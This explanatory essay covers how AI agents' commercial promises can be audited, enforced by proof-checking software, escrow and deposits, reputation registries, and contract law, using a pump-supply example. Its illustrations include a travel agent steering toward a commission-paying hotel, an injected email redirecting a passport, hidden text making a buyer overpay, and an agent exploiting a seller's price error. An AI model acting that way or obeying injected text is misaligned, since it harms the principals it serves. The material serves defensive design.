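An auditor also can't tell from the log whether it is complete. Issuers may register some of their statements and keep others back, and Zhou points out that one missing record breaks the trail for every later step that depends on it. Birkholz and colleagues propose rejecting any statement that comes without a receipt from a trusted service. The supply agreement for the pumps could adopt this rule, so that an amendment counts only once both companies have registered it. Neither side could then hide an amendment or later produce one that had supposedly been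 forgotten. But the rule wouldn't make either company register events that it doesn't need to prove to the other, such as an internal warning in February that the pumps would be late.

Proving that something is not in the log is also harder than proving that it is. An ordinary Merkle tree has no short proof of absence. To establish that the companies never moved the deadline, the auditor has to read every entry or trust the operator's search. Some services use other structures that can prove absence, but SCITT doesn't require them.

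### The audit of the late pumps

The supplier claims that the due date was 15 March and that its agent had no authority to offer a discount. Reid and colleagues observe that no organization has unilateral control over an environment it shares with others, so the manufacturer can't order the supplier to open its files. Suppose the supply agreement gives the auditor access to both companies' documents.

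1. The auditor takes the latest root, checks the witnesses' signatures, and asks for consistency proofs from the roots that each company saved during the deal. They succeed, so both companies have been looking at the same log.
2. Entries 1 and 2 contain the same hash. The auditor recomputes it from the manufacturer's copy of the pump record. The record gives 1 March as the deadline and defines delivery as the handover at the loading bay.
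3. The sales agent's key was valid when the log registered the offer. The acceptance followed on 10 February, two days before the offer expired.
4. The pump record includes the hash of the sales agent's grant. The supplier hands over the grant, or the manufacturer provides its copy, and the hash matches. It permits discounts of up to 10% for late delivery.
5. The auditor reads all eight entries and finds no amendment. Under the agreement, an unregistered one wouldn't count, so the deadline is still 1 March.
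6. In entry 4, the haulier collects the pumps on 9 March. In entries 5 and 6, the haulier and the loading bay confirm their arrival on 11 March, and the log registered both statements that afternoon.
7. Ten days late is two started weeks, which gives 4% of €18,000. The €720 in entry 8 is correct.

The supplier's own haulier signed for the same delivery date, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's word alone. If the pumps had arrived by 1 March, the haulier would also have had to falsify its record of collecting them from the supplier's warehouse on 9 March. The auditor could check more evidence, such as the lorry's tracking data, but this is probably enough for €720.

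The auditor doesn't need to re-run the sales agent's model. The offer is signed with the supplier's key and the supplier's grant allowed the discount, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the model would offer the same terms again. The supplier may still want to re-run the model if it can't understand why its agent gave the discount. How much weight an arbitrator must give the signed offer and the grant is a legal question.

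## Can software make an agent keep its promise or pay for breaking it?

The audit settled the €720 dispute a year after the pumps arrived, and only because the supply agreement gave the auditor access to both companies' documents. Software can act sooner by refusing an action that would break the agreement, moving money automatically after a breach, or warning later customers about a supplier that broke its word. Which of these helps depends on the promise. Refusing an action can keep an agent from spending more than €20,000, but it can't ensure that 40 pumps are delivered, because a program can't load them onto a lorry.

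### A proof with every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to block breaches before they happen. The agent attaches a mathematical proof to each action it requests, and a program called the *Airlock* carries out the action only if the proof is correct. A contract in this system has four main parts:

- *clauses* that must hold at every moment, such as a spending limit
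- a *goal*, such as a finished booking, whose proof triggers payment
- *tools*, the only actions open to the agent, each with a *model* of every state the action could lead to
- a rule for ending the contract otherwise, such as a refund at a deadline

The agent runs inside the Airlock, which also holds the money and documents that the contract covers. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both parties use hardware attestation to check its software before they sign.

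When the agent asks to use a tool with input i, the Airlock itself writes down the statement that the agent has to prove. For every state s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, two things must hold:

1. Some state s′ exists with D(i, s, s′).
2. Every state s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C.

D is the tool's model, and C is all the clauses together. Under the second condition, no outcome the model allows may break a clause. The first rules out actions the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise pass because they would have no outcomes to check.

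The Airlock only checks proofs, which is easy. Finding a proof can be hard, and the agent may hand that work to a separate theorem prover. An ordinary permission system has to decide by itself whether to allow an action, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate immediately. The Airlock can instead enforce any clause that can be stated precisely. Prices and messages may change while the agent works on a proof, so the proof must also cover any changes that could occur within a set number of the Airlock's routine steps. The request lapses after those steps.

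#### A trip for €2,000

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses | Commit at most €2,000, including fees; send the passport only to the consulate; book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Held by the Airlock | The passport, and €300 in escrow for the agency, separate from the travel budget |
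| Goal | Confirmed rooms for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | The agency receives the €300 without further approval from the family |
| Termination | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree on an *expert* when they sign. In this case, the expert is a language model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

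The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking respects the clauses, and the Airlock blocks it. The expert then rates the hotel 5. When the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books one night there for €900.

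Next, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's, and it doesn't have to recognize the email as an attack. It also holds the €300 while the visa is pending. Once the rooms are confirmed and the visa is granted, the agent proves the goal and the agency gets its money.

For a booking that may cost up to q euros, the budget clause comes down to

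committed so far + q ≤ 2,000

The payment tool records q before it instructs the payment provider, so a late charge or a lost reply can't push the total past the limit as long as the provider never charges more than q.

Suppose the second night also costs €900, bringing the total to €1,800. A room for €260 on the third night would make it €2,060, so the agent has to find one for €200 or less. If no hotel with a rating of 7 is that cheap, the agent can't book the third night, and it can't cancel the first two because the contract includes no tool for cancelling. After 30 days the family gets its €300 back but still has €1,800 of hotel rooms for a trip it may not be able to take. Every action respected the contract, but each proof covers only one action, and nobody had to prove that the whole plan would work.

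#### What the proofs guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove four guarantees, which hold even for an agent that an attacker has hijacked or that works against the client:

1. The protection that the clauses describe holds in the world from the start of the contract until it closes.
2. Settlement starts only if the goal has really been reached.
3. The Airlock terminates the contract only for a reason in the contract.
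4. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

The guarantees don't cover whether the agent finishes the job, or whether a payment service completes a transfer after the Airlock requests it. They depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the trip |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets a false proof through |
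| Each tool's model includes everything that can happen during the action | A hotel adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| The contract starts with all clauses satisfied, and the Airlock keeps them satisfied between actions | The Airlock's own routine reacts too late to the deadline |
| The Airlock runs exactly the action whose proof it checked | An intruder swaps the hotel after the check |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the record lists as confirmed |
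| The clauses and goal capture what the parties want | The three rooms are in three different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent can reach the payment account directly |

Rooms in three different cities would satisfy the goal as written, because its formula requires a hotel for each night but doesn't specify a location. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that software could search for such loopholes and show them to the parties before they sign.

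They have also written their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. This is strong evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but no evidence that a particular hotel or payment service satisfies those assumptions.

There is still no evidence from practice. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave evaluating practical use to later work. That evaluation would have to measure how often agents find proofs in time, how much the whole arrangement costs, and how much useful work the agents do, since a system that rejected every action would never break a clause.

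The paper covers one agent under one contract, and a second paper is planned to cover several agents and subcontracts. A supplier with 60 pumps in stock and ten sales agents would need that extension, because a clause against selling more than 60 has to apply to the combined promises of all ten agents.

The manufacturer probably doesn't need the Airlock for the pump order. A signing component that refuses any order above €20,000 enforces the same limit with far less work. Proofs seem more worthwhile when an agent from another company handles something valuable through many linked steps, as with the passport. Neither mechanism can make the supplier deliver, because delivery depends on people and lorries that the software doesn't control.

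### Escrow for the pumps

Even if software can't force the delivery, it can control the money. Suppose the manufacturer puts €18,000 in escrow on 10 February. The holder could be a bank, the marketplace or a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out under fixed rules. Much like the computable contracts described earlier, the smart contract applies the late discount from the pump record. If the pumps arrive ten days late, it pays the supplier €17,280 and returns €720 to the manufacturer. The supplier knows from the start that the money exists, and the manufacturer doesn't have to argue about a deduction.

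Business customers usually pay after delivery, but escrow locks up the manufacturer's money for 29 days before the pumps arrive. At an interest rate of 8% a year, that costs the manufacturer about €114. Escrow also protects only the price, so if the missing pumps stop a production line and cost the manufacturer €50,000, a full refund doesn't cover that loss.

#### Who reports that the pumps arrived?

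A program on a blockchain cannot observe a loading bay, so somebody has to send it a message about what happened there. The program then pays out according to that message. Programmers call the source of such messages an *oracle*.

| Who reports | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's loading bay | A false date of 30 March would raise the reduction from €720 to €1,800 |
| The supplier's haulier | A false date of 1 March would save the supplier €720; a false report of a delivery that never took place would release €18,000 |
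| Both, with two signatures | Either can block the payment by refusing to sign |
| A tracking device on the lorry | It shows where the lorry went but not what was in the crates |
| An independent inspector | The inspector charges a fee and may still make mistakes or take a bribe |

Signing the report doesn't make it true. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a genuine booking confirmation for a room that the hotel later cancels.

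If the haulier falsely reports a delivery, the smart contract pays out the €18,000 as its rules require. Many blockchain payments are irreversible, so the manufacturer has to get its money back from the supplier or the haulier, by persuasion or in court.

A waiting period after each report reduces this risk. Both companies could have three days to object, and if either does, the program pays only the undisputed part. In the pump dispute, the supplier claims €18,000 and the manufacturer accepts that it owes €17,280. The program can pay the €17,280 at once and hold the remaining €720 until an arbitrator signs a decision.

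The program also needs a rule for what happens when no delivery report arrives. If it pays the supplier after 60 days without a report, a supplier that ships nothing still gets paid. If it refunds the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer can get the pumps for free if its loading bay staff never sign for them. Under either rule, the disadvantaged company needs the right to take the case to a person.

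*Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (Arnone and Giacalone, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for consumers' disputes over crypto-assets. Smart contracts would register and timestamp disputes, hold money in escrow and carry out agreed outcomes, while people would decide contested facts. The design is conceptual and concerns a different kind of dispute, but its reason for involving people also applies when nobody can prove to a program that a lorry has arrived.

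### How large must a deposit be?

Holding the price in escrow gives the supplier little to lose by delivering late. Suppose another customer offers €500 a pump, or €2,000 more for all 40. The supplier could sell the pumps to that customer and send the manufacturer replacements more than four weeks late. The late discount is capped at €1,800, so the supplier would still gain €200 even if the manufacturer proved the delay.

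The manufacturer can ask the supplier for a deposit D, which the supplier forfeits if someone proves a breach. Leave the late discount aside for now. Let g be the supplier's gain from the breach and p the probability that the manufacturer can prove it. On average, the breach earns the supplier

g − pD

A *risk-neutral* supplier, one that cares only about its average gain, has no reason to break the promise if this is zero or less. The smallest deposit that deters it is therefore

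D = g ÷ p = €2,000 ÷ 0.8 = €2,500

At exactly €2,500 the supplier is indifferent, and anything above that makes the breach a losing choice.

If the manufacturer can enforce the late discount with the same probability, the discount reduces the deposit needed. The condition becomes 0.8 × (€1,800 + D) ≥ €2,000, so a deposit of €700 is enough.

The deposit depends heavily on p. Without the discount, it rises to €4,000 if the manufacturer can prove only half of all breaches, and to €20,000 if it can prove one in ten, which is more than the pumps cost. A finance department can therefore calculate what signed records and shared logs are worth. If they raise p from 0.5 to 0.8, the supplier can lock up €1,500 less on this order.

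#### What the formula leaves out

Locking up €2,500 for a month is a minor expense on one order. But a supplier with 200 such orders open at any time would have €500,000 tied up. At 8%, that would cost €40,000 a year, and the supplier would pass some of it on in the price of its pumps.

An honest supplier may also lose its deposit by mistake. If q is the probability of a wrongful forfeiture, keeping the promise costs the supplier qD on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes

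g − pD ≤ −qD, or D ≥ g ÷ (p − q)

With q at 5%, the deposit rises to about €2,667, and an honest supplier loses about €133 per order on average. If the process is as likely to punish honest suppliers as dishonest ones, no deposit is large enough.

It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit. Paying the €2,500 to the manufacturer compensates it for a breach but also gives it an incentive to report one falsely. Paying the money to a charity instead removes that incentive but leaves the manufacturer without compensation for a real breach.

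One deposit can't safely back several promises. If the same €2,500 covers ten orders and the supplier breaks all ten, it gains €20,000 and loses €2,500. The holder of the deposit has to reserve a separate amount for each open order.

Finally, a deposit deters only someone who takes the loss into account. The supplier's managers will, and they may configure their sales agent accordingly. But a deposit won't deter a hijacked agent or prevent a lorry from breaking down, and in those cases it serves only as compensation. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance as ways to allocate such losses, and warn that an automatic remedy needs the same scrutiny as any other tool in the contract.

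### Reputation, and suppliers that change their names

The supplier could also lose future sales. Suppose the manufacturer's later orders would bring the supplier €5,000 of profit, and the manufacturer would stop buying after a proven breach. With p at 0.8, the supplier would lose €4,000 on average to gain €2,000, so it needs no deposit to stay honest. Companies that trade regularly rely heavily on this threat of lost sales. A purchasing agent that meets a supplier on the open web for the first time has no later orders to withhold, so it needs information about how the supplier's earlier customers fared.

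ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to provide that information. It went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three registries:

- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file that lists the agent's services.
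- The *Reputation Registry* lets clients publish scores for an agent, with an optional link to evidence such as a proof of payment. An agent's owner can't rate it from the owner's own address.
- The *Validation Registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by repeating a computation.

An owner can praise its own agent from another address. Since an agent's number is transferable, a fraudster could presumably buy a number that already has good scores.

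#### What people actually use it for

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, roughly 12,000 agents in total, had a valid file with at least one working service address. The Validation Registry had no confirmed deployment on any of the main networks.

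Registrations have grown quickly since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. That figure is a count of registry entries, so it doesn't show how many agents offer a service.

The scores were less reliable than the registrations. A single top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90, a threshold the study used for trustworthy agents. Publishing that rating typically cost 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. More than 98% of the ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

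Xiong and colleagues also looked for *Sybils*, the many false identities that one person controls.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags rely on indirect signs, such as accounts that received their first money from the same source, so some flagged reviewers may be honest. But even if half the flags were wrong, a purchasing agent would be foolish to send a stranger €18,000 based on a score that anyone can buy for a few cents.

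#### Starting again under a new name

False praise is more dangerous when a supplier can also change its identity. A supplier that has cheated its customers can register its agent under a new name and buy it a good score. If customers go by the score, a breach costs the supplier's reputation at most the price of building an equally good score. The prospect of losing €5,000 in future profit then no longer deters the supplier, because it can earn the same profit under the new name.

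Customers can respond by distrusting all newcomers, for instance by placing only small orders at first. This makes a new identity less useful, but it also hurts honest newcomers. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, new sellers pay for their initial trust, so a cheat that returns under a new identity has to pay again. This price, k, works like an addition to the deposit, so the condition for deterrence becomes p(D + k) ≥ g. An honest supplier would prefer the deposit, which it gets back.

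Their system, AgentValve, is mainly designed to cap how much a group using fake identities can steal. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller. Suppose only two links of trust, each worth €10,000, run from honest agents to a group of fraudsters. The group can then put at most €20,000 of honest agents' money at risk at any one time, whether it has four identities or 10,000, because every chain has to pass through those two links.

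An €18,000 order would leave €2,000 of that capacity available until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report frees the €18,000 of capacity for later payments, and a bad one removes it permanently.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, with simulated attacks by up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The system needs a set of agents that everyone trusts from the start. Dishonest buyers can also file false complaints to use up trust between honest agents, although they first have to spend money with honest sellers. With chains of up to four links, each euro they spend can destroy up to €3 of trust. The system limits how much a buyer can lose but doesn't refund any losses.

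### Is there nobody to sue?

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that courts can't provide a remedy when agents trade, because nobody can sue an agent or force it to testify. On this view, smart contracts would have to serve as agreement, escrow and court.

But the manufacturer doesn't need to sue an agent, because it bought the pumps from a company with premises, a bank account and an entry in a public register. Ciliberto and colleagues, who favour technical enforcement, acknowledge that the people or companies behind an agent may remain liable for what it does.

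Xu also writes that every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. That person or their employer can be sued. The argument holds better for the agents that the paper hopes for, which would own their wallets and have no human operator. But people would have to choose to build such agents, and customers would have good reason to avoid them because there would be no one to sue.

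Legal remedies can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An agent's operator may be anonymous or on another continent, and a lawyer may cost more than the €720 in dispute. Arnone and Giacalone describe these problems in crypto-asset disputes, where parties often use pseudonyms and it is unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction. These problems would be just as serious if a human had made the deal.

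The proposed substitutes also have narrower uses than Xu suggests. In the paper's example, one agent hires another to perform a computation, and a smart contract releases the payment when it receives a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This can work well for computations, because a program can check the proof, but there is no such proof that 40 pumps are in a warehouse. Xu would also let agents pledge their reputation as collateral for loans. At the prices that Xiong and colleagues measured on ERC-8004, a borrower who defaulted could replace the forfeited reputation for a few cents.

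If the manufacturer knows which company it is dealing with, it can use escrow for the routine payment and still go to court if the escrow program acts on a false report. If it can't find out who runs the supplier's agent, it should risk no more than it would get back from the escrow and the deposit.

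## Will a court or arbitrator hold the organization to its agent's promise?

If the supplier sues for its €720, it could argue that it never agreed to a late discount, because two programs settled the terms and none of its employees read them. Legislators dealt with this argument long before language models existed.

In the United States, the main texts are the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute for the states, and the federal E-SIGN Act. For international trade, UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024).

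| Text | Rule on deals without human review | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 14 | Electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions | Every US state except New York |
| E-SIGN Act | An electronic agent's part in forming a contract is no reason by itself to deny it legal effect, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound | Interstate and foreign commerce across the US, though UETA can take its place in states that adopted it |
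| Model Law, article 5 | Lack of human review is no reason by itself to deny a contract validity | Only in countries that enact it |

Legislation may take a while. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislators to have other priorities, so they have drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which companies can use in their contracts in the meantime. The European Law Institute has not yet approved this working draft.

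The pump companies trade in euros, so a European country's contract law probably governs their deal. The results tend to be similar. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated an airline, rather than its booking computer, as the party that made an automated statement. The court interpreted the statement as a human recipient would have understood it.

All these rules remove an objection, but they do not show that the parties agreed on anything. UETA leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so the supplier can still dispute whether its agent's offer counts as its own, whether the agent had authority, and whether the discount was a mistake.

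### Whose act was the offer?

Under article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out such actions, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. The supplier uses its sales agent to sell pumps, so the discount is the supplier's act even if no one who worked on the model expected it.

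The rule seems to treat two kinds of attack differently. If an attacker manipulates the purchasing agent with hidden text, the manufacturer is still using that agent to buy pumps, so the order is the manufacturer's. If a thief copies the key and signs an order on another computer, the manufacturer isn't using any system. UETA similarly attributes a signature to a person only if it was that person's act. The companies can allocate this loss differently, for example by agreeing that every order signed with a registered key binds its owner until the owner reports the theft.

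*Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known case in which a company tried to deny responsibility for its software. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

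That ruling is well known but has limited value as precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, and it found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract.

Newer lawsuits over AI agents have mostly concerned issues other than whether an agent's promise binds its organization. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 let job applicants pursue a claim that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent. It also cites California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the company's safeguards and public statements on safety. Neither case concerns a deal between two companies' agents, and the paper treats the law on forming such contracts as unsettled.

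### What if the agent exceeded its authority?

A company is bound by a deal when it has given its representative the authority to make it, which is called *actual authority*. It may also be bound by *apparent authority*, when its own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the representative has authority he or she lacks. It can also *ratify* an unauthorized deal by accepting it afterwards.

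These rules developed for people. In American law, only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, and a program is a tool of whoever uses it. Courts could therefore apply agency law to software by analogy, or treat the software's messages as the company's own. The choice may matter little for the pumps, because on either approach a limit the supplier kept to itself is a poor defence, since the manufacturer couldn't have known about it.

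Apparent authority has to come from the company's conduct. An agent can't create its own authority by claiming it, so a message from the sales agent saying "I may offer discounts of up to 10%" proves little. But if the supplier puts the agent on its ordering page, lets it negotiate delivery terms and gives it a key covered by a company certificate, customers can reasonably conclude that it may agree to ordinary terms. In equipment sales, these include a modest discount for late delivery but not the sale of the supplier's factory.

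Signed credentials can also weaken a claim. If the manufacturer received a grant that capped late discounts at 5%, it can't claim it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to promise 10%. Once such grants are routine, a court might even find it unreasonable not to ask for one.

Revocation creates the opposite risk, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man's insanity had ended his representative's actual authority, but he still had to pay a trader who kept dealing with the representative because the trader had received no notice. In the earlier server example, the company cut its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 without telling the seller, so the same reasoning would probably bind the company.

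Blycha and colleagues suggest a contract term under which a revocation counts as notice to the other company as soon as the registry records it. This gives both sides a definite time, but it moves the risk to the other company if its software hasn't yet retrieved the entry. A fairer term might treat notice as given when it reaches that software, or when the credential expires, if that comes first.

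### Mistakes by software

Suppose the sales agent drops two digits and offers the pumps at €4.50 each, €180 for all 40, and the purchasing agent accepts within a second. In many legal systems, a company can get out of such a contract if the other side knew about the error, so a court has to decide what the purchasing program's owner knew.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its price data. B2C2's program then used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which its programmer had set in case it lacked enough data. It sold ether at about 250 times the market rate to traders whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

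Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades, because the program only did what he had programmed it to do. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not foreseen that buyers would pay it by mistake, so the majority held that Quoine was in breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

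The majority's test fits a language model poorly. The purchasing agent's developers never set a rule for pumps priced at €4.50, and may not be able to explain why the model accepted. The agent's log might contain the sentence "this price is probably an error, accept before they notice". The developers didn't know about the error, but a court may still be reluctant to let the manufacturer profit from it. Mance's approach avoids the problem, since any reasonable buyer would suspect that a price 99% below normal was a mistake.

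The Model Law's optional article 8 takes a similar route. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

The €4.50 price meets both conditions, but the late discount meets neither. An agent that negotiates delivery terms can be expected to offer such a discount, and the manufacturer had no reason for suspicion. The rule also covers some cases of prompt injection. If the supplier hid the text that made the purchasing agent pay €495 a pump, the supplier knew the manufacturer didn't expect that price. If a stranger planted the text, the supplier may see only a customer paying somewhat more than usual, and the manufacturer would probably have to pay.

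Companies can also write their own rule. The draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the purposes set in the contract, an action the parties couldn't reasonably expect, or an action that deviates from the settings the user chose in line with the contract. The third definition is risky for the manufacturer, which can't see the supplier's settings, because the supplier has a motive to describe them favourably after a dispute begins. In one version of the draft's attribution term, the user must give prompt notice or stay bound. The supplier's agent signed the discount on 9 February, so an objection first raised in March would probably come too late.

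Under a narrower rule in UETA, if two parties agree on a procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, the one that did can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. If the parties agree to exchange worked price calculations before signing, that exchange might count as such a procedure.

### How much is a signature worth?

The agents' signatures support the claim that both companies agreed to the pump record. UETA defines an electronic signature broadly, as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. American courts also accept hashes to authenticate electronic records, but a judge who admits a record doesn't have to believe it.

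The European Union goes further for some signatures. Its eIDAS regulation distinguishes signatures, which people make, from *electronic seals*, which organizations make. A *qualified* seal needs a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device to hold the key. If the supplier put such a seal on the pump record, a court would presume that the text was unaltered and came from the supplier. To dispute the record, the supplier would have to show that it was false.

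Other qualified services carry presumptions relevant to the earlier parts of the pump deal. A qualified timestamp is presumed to show the right time, and a qualified delivery service creates a presumption about who sent a message, who received it and when. Amendments in 2024 added a presumption about the order and integrity of entries in a qualified electronic ledger.

An agent's own key normally gets none of these benefits, however well the software protects it. To get them, the company would need to have its signing component send each record to a qualified seal service. A seal shows that the record came from the supplier's systems, but it doesn't establish authority, and whether the supplier consented to everything in the record remains a question of national law. Two ordinary signatures and a shared log are probably enough for an €18,000 order, but a qualified seal may be worth the trouble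 for a €2 million order from a stranger.

### The Legal Context Protocol

A signature is useful only if the court can find the text it covers. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a provider of private dispute resolution, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to keep track of that text. The AAA's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists Google, IBM and the payments company Circle among the founding contributors.

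A seller places a small file called legal-context.json at a fixed address on its website. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, says in its description of the published files that the released version requires only one entry, a secure web address for the terms. Sellers can add the remaining entries in four levels.

| Level | What it adds | What it would prove about the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The address of the terms | Where the supplier keeps its terms |
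| 2. Provable | A SHA-256 hash of the terms | Which version applied |
| 3. Signed | The buyer's signature over that hash, the deal's details and the time | That the manufacturer accepted those terms |
| 4. Integrated | A dispute procedure, a jurisdiction and contacts for claims | Where the two companies agreed to settle disputes |

At Level 2 the supplier has to serve exactly the same bytes each time an agent requests its terms. It sends a hash of the terms with its proposal, before payment. The purchasing agent checks the terms against the hash, stops if they don't match and otherwise saves a copy. This catches changes made after the agent first reads the terms and before it buys.

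The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, from a pre-release draft, shows how a buyer might choose a level based on what is at stake. Its purchasing agent buys a single data request under Level 1, with a $10 cap, and joins a monthly plan under Level 2. An annual commitment of $25,000 requires Level 3, and a person has to approve it because the agent may sign alone only up to $10,000. At Level 4 the agent also checks that the seller's arbitration rules are on the buyer's approved list.

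In Level 3, the buyer signs. In the pump dispute, the supplier denies the discount, so the manufacturer needs the supplier's signature. In the draft's example, the seller's receipt repeats the hash and confirms the deal, but the example doesn't mention a signature by the seller. The two companies could solve this by using the pump record, which both agents sign, as the hashed terms.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol (LCP) "does not make an agreement enforceable". In the association's podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its president, Bridget McCormack, presents LCP as a way to find and preserve legal terms. The podcast's summary adds that LCP doesn't solve problems with an agent's authority or a model's mistakes. Both of LCP's stewards have a commercial interest in it, since one runs arbitrations and the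 other sells document verification.

#### Does going ahead amount to consent?

According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, a draft page, an agent that finds the terms and proceeds with the purchase has consented to them. Four Pillars describes the released version the same way.

The draft bases this claim on the law of "browsewrap and clickwrap" agreements, but American courts treat the two differently. Courts usually enforce clickwrap agreements, which the customer accepts by clicking a button. In a browsewrap agreement, the website only links to the terms, and courts enforce them if the customer knew about them or a reasonable customer would have noticed them. In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a customer who had ordered tablets to the site's terms, although every page had a link to them at the bottom.

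UETA doesn't fill the gap either. Section 14 lets two programs form a contract, but doesn't make a seller's published terms part of it.

The closest support comes from *Register.com v Verio* (2004), in which Verio's software queried a database of website owners every day, and each answer came with conditions of use. Verio admitted it knew the conditions, and the appeals court held it to them, comparing it to someone who takes an apple from a stand every day after seeing the price. An LCP agent that downloads the terms, records them and then buys is in a similar position, and the seller can argue for consent with more evidence than most websites have.

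The argument is much weaker if the agent never opened the file. It is also weaker if the purchasing agent sends the manufacturer's own standard terms with its order, as companies often do, because each side then has terms that the other supposedly accepted by going ahead with the deal. There are several legal rules for resolving this "battle of the forms", and none depends on where the terms are stored.

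The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, also a draft, is more cautious than the Level 1 page. It says it is unsettled whether these doctrines extend to autonomous agents, and it finds no binding authority on whether a purchase at Level 1 binds the agent's principal. Without a hash, the parties may also disagree about which version of the terms the agent found. Level 1 is therefore a reasonable basis for a $5 data request but a poor one for an €18,000 order.

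The same appendix overstates European law on Level 3 when it says that "advanced" electronic signatures, the grade below qualified, have a presumptive legal effect. Under eIDAS, a court can't reject an advanced signature just because it is electronic, but only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal standing as a handwritten one.

### Agreeing on the rules before the first order

Blycha and colleagues propose a different starting point, the *Cross-Enterprise Relationship Contract* (CERC). Two companies sign a head agreement about their agents' dealings before those agents trade. It comes in three tiers:

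- A *root* contract covers all routine dealings between the two companies.
- A *capability* contract covers one kind of business, such as buying spare parts, and the companies can reuse it for every agent that does this work.
- An *object* contract covers one agent with unusual powers, such as a purchasing agent that may spend €2 million.

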